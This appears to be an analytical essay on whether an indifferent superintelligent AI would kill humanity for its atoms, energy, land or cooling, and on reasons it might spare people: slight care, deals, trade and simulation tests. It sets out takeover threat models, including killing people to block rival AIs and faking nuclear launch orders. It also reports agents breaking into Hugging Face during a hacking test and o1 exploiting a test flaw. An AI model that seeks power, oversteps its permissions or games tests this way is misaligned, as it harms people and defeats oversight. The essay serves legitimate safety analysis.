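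The argument for existential catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that countries seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give at least modest weight to people in other countries. This is a reason to doubt the premise that an AI would be fully indifferent, but not the premise that it would seek resources.

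Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a scientist who wants to influence a government might gain more from a famous discovery or from a seat on a committee, depending on the policy. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent with that much power doesn't need to choose between kinds of influence.

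The premise that an AI would want our resources is strongest if we grant that it could take them. That fits Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter fairly well, since the AI there can already rearrange the solar system. Critics have shown that the usefulness of resources alone doesn't imply that most goals make an AI dangerous. But their arguments are less reassuring to anyone who expects a single AI to become overwhelmingly powerful and have an unlimited goal that leaves people out.

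### Evidence from real models

Until recently, there was little evidence for or against these arguments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical case weak, and found no convincing real-world example of it. Language models sometimes expressed a wish for power, but they might just have been repeating what people write about AI.

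In an experiment from the same year, language models trained to get the highest score in games took the most power-seeking actions, according to a later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). This supports the claim that power is useful for reaching a target, at least in games that reward it. The revision also warns against simply punishing a model whenever it seeks power. Since power often leads to results that earn rewards, the model might learn to seek it only when nobody is looking.

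A clearer case of AI harming outsiders in pursuit of an unrelated target came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated why and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

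The agents' behavior toward Hugging Face looks somewhat like a small-scale case of the indifference argument. They apparently had no grudge against the company, and its computers were a means to their goal. This is hard to explain with theories that expect AI to harm people only when someone tells it to. It is also better evidence than a model's remarks about power, because the agents actually did it.

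But it falls far short of establishing the five premises. It doesn't show that the agents gave other people no weight, since they might have given them some and still gone ahead, or misjudged what the test allowed. They wanted information about one test, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that they wanted ever more resources for their own sake. Breaking into a company's computer systems also takes only skill with software, while taking human bodies, farmland and sunlight would require control over a large part of the physical world. METR's finding provides almost no evidence about whether an AI with that control would gain enough from people's matter and energy to make taking them worthwhile.

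## What an AI would gain from human bodies and the human habitat

Yudkowsky's 2008 sentence is about atoms, so an obvious test is to consider their mass. We know the relevant masses and energies fairly well.

### Atoms

Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms, children included, have a total mass of 4 × 10^11 kilograms. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, lists the Earth's radius as 6,370 kilometres and its average density as 5,522 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives it a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. People make up about one part in 15 trillion of that.

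An AI that built its machines from diamond would care most about carbon. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the total carbon in each kind of living thing. The first three rows of the table come from that paper, and the rest from Freitas.

| Where the carbon is | Kilograms of carbon | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 × 10^10 | 1 |
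| Livestock | 10^11 | 2 times |
| All living things | 5.5 × 10^14 | 9,000 times |
| Air | 8 × 10^14 | 13,000 times |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10^16 | 170,000–330,000 times |
| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 3.8 × 10^16 | 630,000 times |
| Rock, down to 50 kilometres | about 10^19 | 170 million times |

(Freitas's own total for the air is a third lower, apparently because he treated a share by volume as a share by weight. The table corrects this, using his carbon dioxide level of 362 parts per million.)

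Land plants take about 1.2 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon out of the air each year, so every four and a half hours they collect as much carbon as all human bodies contain.

An element's concentration matters to a miner as well as its total amount. Carbon makes up 23 per cent of a human body by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, so living things are about 700 times as rich in it as rock. Coal is richer still, and it holds at least eighteen times as much carbon as all living things. Bodies are also a poor source of other elements, such as silicon. The machine parts that Freitas examined are between 4 and 53 per cent silicon. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the crust but only 0.03 per cent of a human body, so an AI that used people for parts would still have to mine it.

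### Energy

Bodies also contain chemical energy, which an AI could release by burning them. According to Freitas, plants store about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they take in. If we apply that to people, the calculation is:

6 × 10^10 kg × 3.8 × 10^7 J/kg = 2.3 × 10^18 J

The Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so all human bodies together hold as much energy as 13 seconds of that sunlight. This estimate may be low, because people are fattier than plants. A 50-kilogram person with 10 kilograms of fat, at 39 million joules per kilogram, and 8 kilograms of protein, at 18 million, would hold about 530 million joules. That raises the figure for humanity to 24 seconds.

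The same calculation for all living things gives 2.1 × 10^22 joules, or 1.4 days of sunlight. Plants hold about four-fifths of it.

A human body would not supply enough energy to turn it into machinery. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of diamond-like product would release about 100 million joules as heat, unless the process were extraordinarily efficient. Processing the 11 kilograms of carbon in a 50-kilogram person would therefore take about 1,100 million joules, twice what the body could supply.

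In the literal version of the argument, the AI would gain a tiny but positive amount of energy from each human body. A person's 530 million joules are about 150 kilowatt-hours, roughly five days of electricity for an American household, and collecting someone who can't resist would take far less energy. An AI with an unlimited goal and no reason to hold back would eventually do it. But it would first do the jobs that yield more net energy, which would include almost any job that involves coal or sunlight.

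Defenders of the argument usually talk about the whole biosphere instead of human bodies. They point out that an AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun, so living things would be worth collecting if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. They also estimate that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. That agrees with Freitas, who puts the energy in living things on land at about 10^8 joules per square metre, against at most 10^7 joules of visible sunlight over an eight-hour day. If we count all wavelengths and use Bar-On's smaller total for living things, the ratio on land falls to about four.

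Either way, the AI gets energy equal to a few days of sunlight, and gets it only once. This would matter most to an AI that could not yet collect much sunlight. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), the world used 1.8 × 10^5 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. At that rate, the energy in the biosphere would last 32 years. For an AI that had only just taken over humanity's power stations, forests would be a very large store of energy. Coal would hold at least sixteen times as much, but an indifferent AI could burn both.

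### Land, sunlight and oxygen

An AI could also kill people without touching their bodies, by using what they live on. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, notes that a human being runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. That is less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But people get those watts from food, which needs farmland, daylight and a tolerable climate, and an AI might have other uses for all of these.

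Anissimov's figures for his building-sized nanocomputer imply that solar panels supply ten watts per square metre. At that rate, an AI that used as much energy as the whole world does now would need 2 million square kilometres of panels, about 1.4 per cent of the land. It could put them in deserts, where they would affect few people. An AI that used fifty times as much energy would need 70 per cent of the land, leaving little to farm. Human energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800, and at that pace a fiftyfold increase takes two centuries. An AI that doubled its machinery every year would reach the same increase in less than six years.

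An AI that wanted more power than the Earth's surface can supply would have to collect sunlight in space. The usual proposal is a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of mirrors and solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave us in the dark. Whether the Earth would also freeze, as people who make this argument often say, depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. All the energy the swarm uses has to leave eventually, and if it leaves as infrared radiation in every direction, the Earth will receive about as much energy as before. If the swarm sends its heat elsewhere, the air will at first cool by about two degrees a day, less near the oceans. People would starve in either case, because plants cannot live on infrared.

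One of Freitas's scenarios is "gray dust", a worldwide blanket of floating, solar-powered machines that build copies of themselves out of air and block sunlight from the ground.

Oxygen is much less likely to run out. The air contains 1.1 × 10^18 kilograms of it, and Freitas calculates that burning every living thing would use only half a per cent, even with an estimate of the biosphere about twice as large as Bar-On's. An AI could also burn all the coal and undersea methane he lists. Burning carbon uses 2.7 times its weight in oxygen, and burning methane uses twice as much per kilogram of carbon because its hydrogen burns too. Together, the fires would use at most 15 per cent of the oxygen, leaving people with air about as thin as Denver's. The greenhouse effect would be a far more serious problem, because the fires would release up to fifty times as much carbon as the air held in 2000.

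### Waste heat

Heat might be a danger even if an AI left the farms, the Sun and the air alone. Nearly all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If machines add heat, the surface therefore warms until it radiates the extra away. Balbi and Lingam's formula for this amounts to:

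new temperature = old temperature × (1 + added power / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. The Earth absorbs about 70 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, some 1.2 × 10^17 watts. If machines released the same amount again as heat, the temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, to 342 kelvin, or 69 °C.

The table gives the warming for other amounts of added power, with the harm that Balbi and Lingam associate with it.

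| Added power, in watts | Warming | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | 0.01 °C | World energy use in 2022 |
| 10^15 | 0.6 °C | The "heat limit" discussed below |
| 10^16 | 6 °C | If rapid, might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 2.1 × 10^16 | 12 °C | Large areas too hot for mammals like us |
| 8.8 × 10^16 | 42 °C | The planet could start to lose its water |
| 1.2 × 10^17 | 54 °C | Equal to all absorbed sunlight |

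These figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out other changes that warming sets off. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors or power beamed down from space, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But they also absorb light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. If perfectly black panels covered the planet, the formula gives 27 degrees of warming.

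#### A limit of 10^15 watts

Writers on nanotechnology noticed this problem early. Anissimov quotes a 2001 paper by Robert Bradbury, which puts the heat the planet can tolerate at around 10^15 watts. Freitas had used the same figure in *Nanomedicine*. Climatologists had speculated that an extra 2 × 10^15 watts, about 1 per cent of sunlight, might melt the polar ice caps, and Freitas took 10^15 watts as a fairly generous maximum.

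The limit of 10^15 watts matters to people who want to keep their climate, but exceeding it would not kill everyone at once. Spread over the globe, 10^15 watts is about 2 watts per square metre. According to Balbi and Lingam, the greenhouse gases released by people already have an effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre.

An AI that stayed on Earth would run short of cooling long before it ran short of atoms, because the limit allows for so few machines. Freitas assumed that working nanorobots would give off 10^7 watts per cubic metre, so 10^8 cubic metres of them would reach the limit. They would weigh about 10^11 kilograms, a quarter of the weight of humanity.

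Within the limit of 10^15 watts, an AI could perform 10^31 operations a second at Anissimov's 10^16 operations per joule. That is as much computing as 10^16 human brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. An AI that did not care about the climate could exceed the limit. If it let the surface reach the boiling point of water, it could use 2.2 × 10^17 watts according to the formula, which would give it 220 times as much computing. The real figure would be lower because a hotter atmosphere would trap more heat, but the gain would still be very large.

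Our need for a cool planet seems to me a far better reason to fear an indifferent AI than the atoms in our bodies. Burning everyone would give the AI a few seconds' worth of sunlight, once, while ignoring that need could multiply its power on Earth by a hundred or more for as long as it stayed.

#### Heat as a speed limit

In his 2000 paper, Freitas asked how quickly self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. He found that heat would slow them down more than distance would. Machines drifting on the wind from a single point would take about a month to spread around the world, and machines released from a million places would take 40 minutes. But building each kilogram of machines would release heat, and if they built too fast, they would burn the biomass they feed on.

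He calculated the shortest time for the last round of copying by dividing the heat released in that round by the rate at which the planet can shed extra heat at a given temperature. With 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter and 100 million joules per kilogram, the round releases 5 × 10^23 joules. If the planet warms by only 4 degrees, it can shed an extra 10^16 watts, so the round takes about 20 months. If it warms to the boiling point of water, it can shed about 3.7 × 10^17 watts, and the round takes around two weeks. Bar-On's lower estimate of the biosphere's mass would roughly halve both times.

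Freitas concluded from this that watchful authorities could stop the replicators, because fast ones would be hot enough for satellites to detect and slow ones would leave time to respond. This is fairly reassuring about an accident with nanomachines, but much less so about a superintelligence that nobody could stop even after detecting the heat. Diamond does not burn in air below about 870 kelvin, so the machines could keep working at temperatures that no person could survive.

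An AI might get around the heat limit in ways that would not necessarily help us. A giant sunshade would allow for more machine heat by blocking sunlight, which plants need. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, a 1999 discussion on the Extropians' list, one contributor suggested pumping coolant up to radiators on top of very tall diamond stalks. Enough radiators to cool a planet would also shade it. Freitas thought that the only way to avoid the limit and keep the Earth's ecology was to move into space.

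### Why not go somewhere else?

Many people object that an AI would get its matter and energy from space instead. The Earth is a very small part of the Solar System, and space has plenty of matter, plenty of sunlight and nobody to get in the way. They are right about the quantities. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so in about 55 millionths of a second it produces as much energy as all living things contain.

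Abundant resources elsewhere do not protect us from an AI with an unlimited goal, because it can use the Earth as well. It might also want the Sun. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and an AI that took it apart to build computers would end our daylight without coming near the Earth. Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at only 4.5 × 10^-10, but an AI that doesn't care about the Earth would still gain slightly by taking that share.

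The order in which the AI uses resources also matters. It would start on the Earth, where its computers, factories and power stations are. If it were in a hurry, it might use up the surface before its projects in space had produced anything. How much it would lose by sparing the Earth depends on how long it would take to get resources from space instead.

#### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a version of this alternative in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that an advanced civilisation could easily spread to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens. Their plan was to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, then use about six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

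Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn half of it into more collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collected becomes usable power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. Growth is slow at first but speeds up sharply, so most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years.

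*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* disputes this part of the paper, and heat does seem to be a serious difficulty. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, the other nine-tenths come to 1.6 × 10^31 joules. Some of it would stay in chemical bonds, but if most of it became heat on the planet over four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate it away. At a surface temperature of 2,000 kelvin, the job would take more than seven thousand years, unless the machines had enormous radiators or shipped the heat out with the cargo.

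But an AI would not need all of Mercury to do better than it could on Earth. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors provides three gigawatts, enough to mine the material for another 134 square kilometres each year. With the five-year delay, the swarm grows to about 700 square kilometres after ten years, more than 200,000 after fifteen and about 50 million after twenty. By then it has used about a billionth of Mercury's mass and supplies more usable power than the Earth absorbs in sunlight. The mining heats Mercury less than the Sun does.

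#### The cost of waiting

The first square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 4,000 tonnes. An AI could build that without using any farmland, and could run a great many computers on Earth within the heat limit while the swarm grew.

Suppose, pessimistically, that sparing the Earth meant starting with a fleet of collectors 220 times smaller, in proportion to the power available here. The swarm in this plan grows more than a hundredfold every five years, so the delay would be about five years. If the AI's machines could double every three hours, as Drexler hoped, the delay would be less than a day.

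Defenders of the argument reply that even a short delay would make an AI lose whole galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, the furthest of them 13 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by roughly one light-year. The reachable volume shrinks by three times the fraction by which the distance shrinks, or about one part in 4.4 billion. The AI would therefore lose about one galaxy for each year of delay.

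Burning the biosphere would save at most 1.4 days for an AI that could already use all the Earth's sunlight. That time is worth about a 280th of a galaxy, which is less than a trillionth of what the AI could have. In a galaxy like ours, with 250 billion stars, a 280th is still almost 900 million stars. An AI that only wanted as many stars as possible would burn every forest on Earth to get them, but one that cared even slightly about forests might not.

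Fear of rivals would give an AI a stronger reason to hurry than the expansion of the universe would. If the AI expected people to build a competitor within a year, a swarm that took twenty years to produce a net gain would come too late, and the AI would want all the power it could get from the Earth immediately. But people might still be able to stop such an AI, and its waste heat would be visible from space, so it would have to weigh the extra power against the risk that someone would notice and try.

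## Whether an AI would spare people because it costs so little

An AI that delayed its expansion by a year to keep the Earth habitable would lose about one galaxy out of the 4.1 billion it could otherwise reach. Many people find such figures comforting. If sparing humanity means giving up almost nothing, an AI needs almost no reason to do it, and it would be odd for the AI to have none.

The main objection to the fifth premise, that an AI gains more than it loses by taking our resources, is that it would give up very little by sparing us. When the gain is tiny, even a tiny W (the value the AI would lose by harming people) is enough to stop it. But W is zero for an indifferent AI, so people who make this objection have to explain why W would be above zero.

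In his 2024 essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky attacked a version that skips this step, held by people who thought superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, does not give people $77 just because they want it, even though $77 is as small a fraction of his $170 billion fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light.

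The figure is correct. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the surface area of a sphere with the same radius as its orbit, or (R/2d)^2. With an Earth radius R of 6.4 × 10^6 metres and an orbital radius d of 1.5 × 10^11 metres, that is 4.55 × 10^-10, or $77 out of $170 billion.

That figure is a minimum, though. The Sun is about a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so through an Earth-sized gap in a swarm of collectors we would see only a sliver of it. For us to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be more than half as wide as the Sun. About 1.2 × 10^-5 of the sunlight would escape through it, equivalent to $2 million of Arnault's money. The AI could recover nearly all of the extra light by placing more collectors further out to catch what misses the Earth.

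Yudkowsky is right that an AI's vast resources would not by themselves protect anyone. He also grants that the billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. Yudkowsky's opponents had left out the corresponding condition, that the AI would have to want to spare people.

### How slight is slight?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates in unusual detail how much an AI would give up by sparing people. He expects that keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If each year of delay loses the AI one galaxy, a month would lose it about one part in 50 billion of its eventual resources. Preserving the Earth would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth.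 An AI with very little concern for people might therefore keep them alive in a way that gives up little, such as housing them in shelters while it boils the oceans.

Whether slight care is enough depends on how the AI weighs it. Suppose an AI adds up everything it values, and values each human life as much as one star. Eight billion people are then worth eight billion stars. If waiting a year would lose it a galaxy like ours, with 250 billion stars, it would wait less than twelve days for us. For it to wait a full year, it would have to value each life at about 31 stars, which is more than slight care.

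If the AI values each doubling of its resources equally, however much it already has, then losing one galaxy in 4.1 billion barely matters to it. It would wait the year even if it valued a doubling about three billion times as much as humanity's survival.

A reader objected to Greenblatt that valuing something slightly doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth would buy. He thinks people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy. The reader thought this was a good description of people and committees, but not of AIs trained by trial and error.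 The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would weigh a human life against a galaxy.

An impatient AI could also lose a lot by delaying its plans to spare us. If it values everything half as much for each year it has to wait, it loses 5.6 per cent of that value by waiting a month. A race between AIs has a similar effect, because an AI that pauses for a month while its rivals double every year falls 5.6 per cent behind them. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, since much of the value would be gone before the AI finished, and would make the AI more willing to accept a deal.

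Some AIs might not want to expand at all. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. As an example of the persistence that companies reward, he cites a hacking test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test set-up, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows that training can make a model very persistent at a task, but wanting to finish a task is very different from wanting all the sunlight. His stronger argument is that if many companies build AIs, a single one that wants to expand is enough to threaten people, unless the others restrain it.

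### Care picked up in training

An AI might care about people a little because its makers tried to make it care a lot and partly succeeded, or because it learned from human writing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this possibility against Soares in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano accepted the claim in the title, but not the idea that an AI would "care so little about humans that it just kills them all". He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

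Soares conceded that if an AI would spend even a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak creatures what they want, "in precisely the right way", the people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that training would produce exactly that kind of care. An AI could value one of the many things that resemble kindness to humans and still have no use for us.

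Suppose that training leaves an AI with a preference for satisfied users. A living person uses about 100 watts and is often dissatisfied. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does 10^15 operations per second, so a simulated user would need a tenth of a watt on a nanocomputer that does 10^16 operations per joule. The AI could run a thousand simulated users, all of them satisfied, on the power that one living person uses. Such an AI would not be indifferent to humans in general, but it would have no more reason to spare the existing ones than an indifferent AI would.

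Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He objected only to the idea that it would not care either way, and to predictions about its behaviour based on that idea. An AI that replaces us with delighted simulations does not fit Yudkowsky's 2008 description of an indifferent AI, which neither loves nor hates us, because it acts on a distorted preference about people. People die in both cases, but a theory of training that explained one of these AIs might not explain the other.

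Greenblatt thinks that respect for what existing creatures want is fairly natural for a mind to have. If humanity met aliens who didn't want their planet turned into computers, he doubts that we would do anything as bad to them as killing them. Another reader replied with the example of a planet of conscious paperclip enthusiasts whose conventional morality requires them to build a paperclip maximiser and then die along with their children. Many humans would want to rescue the children by force, which suggests that human respect for the wishes of others has limits.

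Our treatment of animals is also mixed evidence. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reports that Christiano expected AI to be at least somewhat nice, in the way that people are somewhat nice to animals. People set aside nature reserves and spend freely on their pets, but they also raise tens of billions of chickens a year in bad conditions. An AI that treated us as we treat animals would probably keep some of us alive, but it might keep us in conditions we wouldn't want.

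A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that human values range from the Buddha's to Stalin's, and that an AI that had learned them all could act on any of them. The commenter also asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. An AI that could turn any matter into descendants it loved would face that choice constantly. Love of one's own family is a human value too, so this is a good reply to the hope that a little of every human value would be enough for an AI to spare people.

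An AI trained on human writing is more likely to have some regard for people than a mind found by blind search. It seems much less likely that this regard would be for living people and their actual wishes, and also survive whatever changes the AI makes to itself on the way to superintelligence. Greenblatt puts the chance of the right sort of slight kindness at roughly 50 per cent. A sceptical reader of his notes put it at 1 per cent, arguing that developers who could get that much right would probably have prevented the takeover. But the developers might have got it right by luck, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects.

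### Deals with a cautious AI

In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that AIs may be imperfectly aligned without being catastrophically misaligned, and that an AI that dislikes risk might accept a deal instead of trying to take over. His argument did not rely specifically on AIs caring slightly about people. People could offer AIs income and decent treatment, so that they had something to lose, and pay them for revealing that they or other AIs were misaligned. He compared this with rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have too much to lose.

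Suppose an AI's satisfaction with x units of resources is x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 as x grows. People offer it 100 units, for a satisfaction of 0.91. A successful takeover would get it a million units, for a satisfaction of almost exactly 1, and a failed one would leave it with nothing, so it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent. An AI that valued every unit equally would rebel if its chance were above one in ten thousand.

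So aversion to risk could help a great deal while an AI is weak, but a superintelligence might well have a better than 91 per cent chance of taking over. Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes this point in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He adds that taking control can be the safer choice for an AI, because people left in charge might build another AI that is less averse to risk. He also expects AIs to break their promises once they are strong enough to take over. MacAskill had anticipated the worry that people might not be able to make deals with AIs, and answered that "the right response is to make sure that we can."

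An AI trained on human writing might start out cautious, because people are. A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin seems to show that even mild caution would have a large effect. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, and weighs all bets consistently, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. An AI with the same mild caution would never gamble what it had for a galaxy. But Rabin concluded that people don't weigh bets in this consistent way, because those who refuse the small bet would happily accept a large enough version of the big one. An AI that learned its caution from us might learn the inconsistency too.

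MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition, and wants to try many measures at once, including the deals and ways to slow the fastest stage of AI progress. The deals look most useful for an AI that is capable enough to do damage but not yet sure of winning.

### Trade

Another hope is that an AI would spare people because it could gain from trading with them. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, it works 25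 hours and Sylvania 45.

Trade leaves both countries better off. But Ricardo's law compares trading only with leaving each other alone. Suppose Freedonia could also seize Sylvania's land with 5 hours' work, and machines on the land would then make all the hotdogs and buns Freedonia wants.

| What Freedonia does | Hours it works |
|---|---|
| Makes everything itself | 26 |
| Trades on the terms in Yudkowsky's example | 25 |
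| Trades on the harshest terms Sylvania would accept | 22 |
| Takes the land | 5 |

Trade can save Freedonia at most 4 hours, even if it keeps all the gains, while taking Sylvania's land saves it 21 hours. Sylvania is safe only if its land is worth less to Freedonia than its trade, or if it can make the conquest take Freedonia more than 17 extra hours.

The comparison looks unfavourable for real people. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. At the ten watts per square metre that Anissimov's figures imply, solar panels on that land would supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run twenty of Nvidia's B200 chips. By Carlsmith's central estimate, those chips do as much arithmetic as forty human brains. Nanocomputers that do 10^16 operations per joule would match about 200,000 brains on the same power. Arithmetic is only a rough guide to the value of work, the chips cost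 money, and an AI could start with deserts. But once it ran short of other places for its panels, a person would have to be remarkably productive for their work to be worth more to the AI than the cropland.

Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage still held after cars arrived, but horses were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. An AI with molecular nanotechnology might know how to turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner. He adds that plenty of horses are still alive because some people enjoy having them around. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't protect people from an AI that could easily take their land, though people might survive,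 as those horses did, if somebody cared about them.

### Curiosity, bargaining and fear of a test

An indifferent AI might keep people for what it could learn from them. We may be the only example of evolved intelligence it can study, and some writers hope it would preserve the Earth as a kind of museum. But an AI that wants information would not need the people once it had recorded that information. At one byte per synapse, a record of every living person's synapses would take 6.4 × 10^24 bits, which would fit into 13 kilograms of molecular memory if each bit used a hundred carbon atoms. This assumes that one byte per synapse captures everything of interest. A curious AI might also want to see what people do next, but it could do that with a few thousand of them.

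An AI might also spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would trade for live humans, or who would be more willing to cooperate with an AI that had spared them. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously, along with *acausal trade*, a deal between parties who can never communicate, in which each works out what the other would do and acts on the result. For instance, in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there are other branches of the world where people did build a safe AI. Those people could use a little of their universe for whatever our AI wants, on condition that it is the kind of AI that spares humans.

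Such a deal would have to give the AI at least as much as it lost by sparing us, about one part in 4 billion for a year's delay. If one branch in ten went well and each offered a millionth of its resources, the AI would receive hundreds of times more than it needed, but if only one branch in a million went well, the same offer would be hundreds of times too small. Greenblatt's sceptical reader made roughly this objection. The reader thought aliens a better prospect but still put them at only 5 to 10 per cent, because they would have to want humans in particular to survive and not be satisfied with a trillion other happy creatures. Soares thinks the scenario is too specific to be likely. He also notes that an AI could store scans of people and sell those, which most people would call death.

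Finally, the AI may suspect that it is in a simulation built by someone who wants to see how it treats weaker creatures. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything for failing the test would outweigh what it would lose from a year's delay. But the tester might just as well prefer an AI that shows no mercy, and an equal chance of that would cancel out the first. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that a kind tester is more likely than a cruel one, by at least about one chance in 4 billion. Kind testers may be more likely, since creatures that want to survive would probably design such tests with their own survival in mind. But whether an AI would agree depends on how it reasons, which nobody can predict.

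Some people are already appealing directly to future AIs. *Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter that asks an AI to spare humanity and the ecological conditions it depends on, with reasons meant to appeal to the AI's own interests. The letter is meant to end up in training data, so that an AI reads it before gaining the power to replace us. The letter describes this plan as probably quixotic.

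### Killing people to win

All these reasons for mercy are small, and they work only because sparing us would take so few resources. An AI might have other reasons to kill people, which would mean giving up much more to spare them. Soares points out that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another if left alone. Suppose that leaving people free raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a thousand. Sparing them would then mean an expected loss of a thousandth of all it could have, about four million times the loss from a year's delay. Slight care for people would be far too weak to justify that loss.

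Greenblatt agrees that very small motives to spare people would probably not prevent these deaths. He says killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help an AI keep power it had not fully secured. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill people, and that if many AIs had escaped human control, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from something like a pandemic.

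It is less clear that mass killing would be useful. Human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, which Greenblatt takes as some evidence that an AI takeover might be too. One reader objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries that live off minerals need very few of their citizens, yet a quiet coup is often the better plan even there. Killing people early would provoke a stronger response, so an AI that can gain power slowly might do better to wait. Once it was safe from retaliation, it might have no need to kill anyone.

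Another reader worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people. That is still up to two billion deaths, and starting such a war would take a much less capable AI than rearranging the Solar System would.

An AI that only wants to prevent a rival could also leave people alive but take away their computers. If people kept trying to rebuild them, this would be worse for the AI than killing everyone, but still much better than leaving people free. An AI with even moderate regard for people might choose this option.

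### How many people would die

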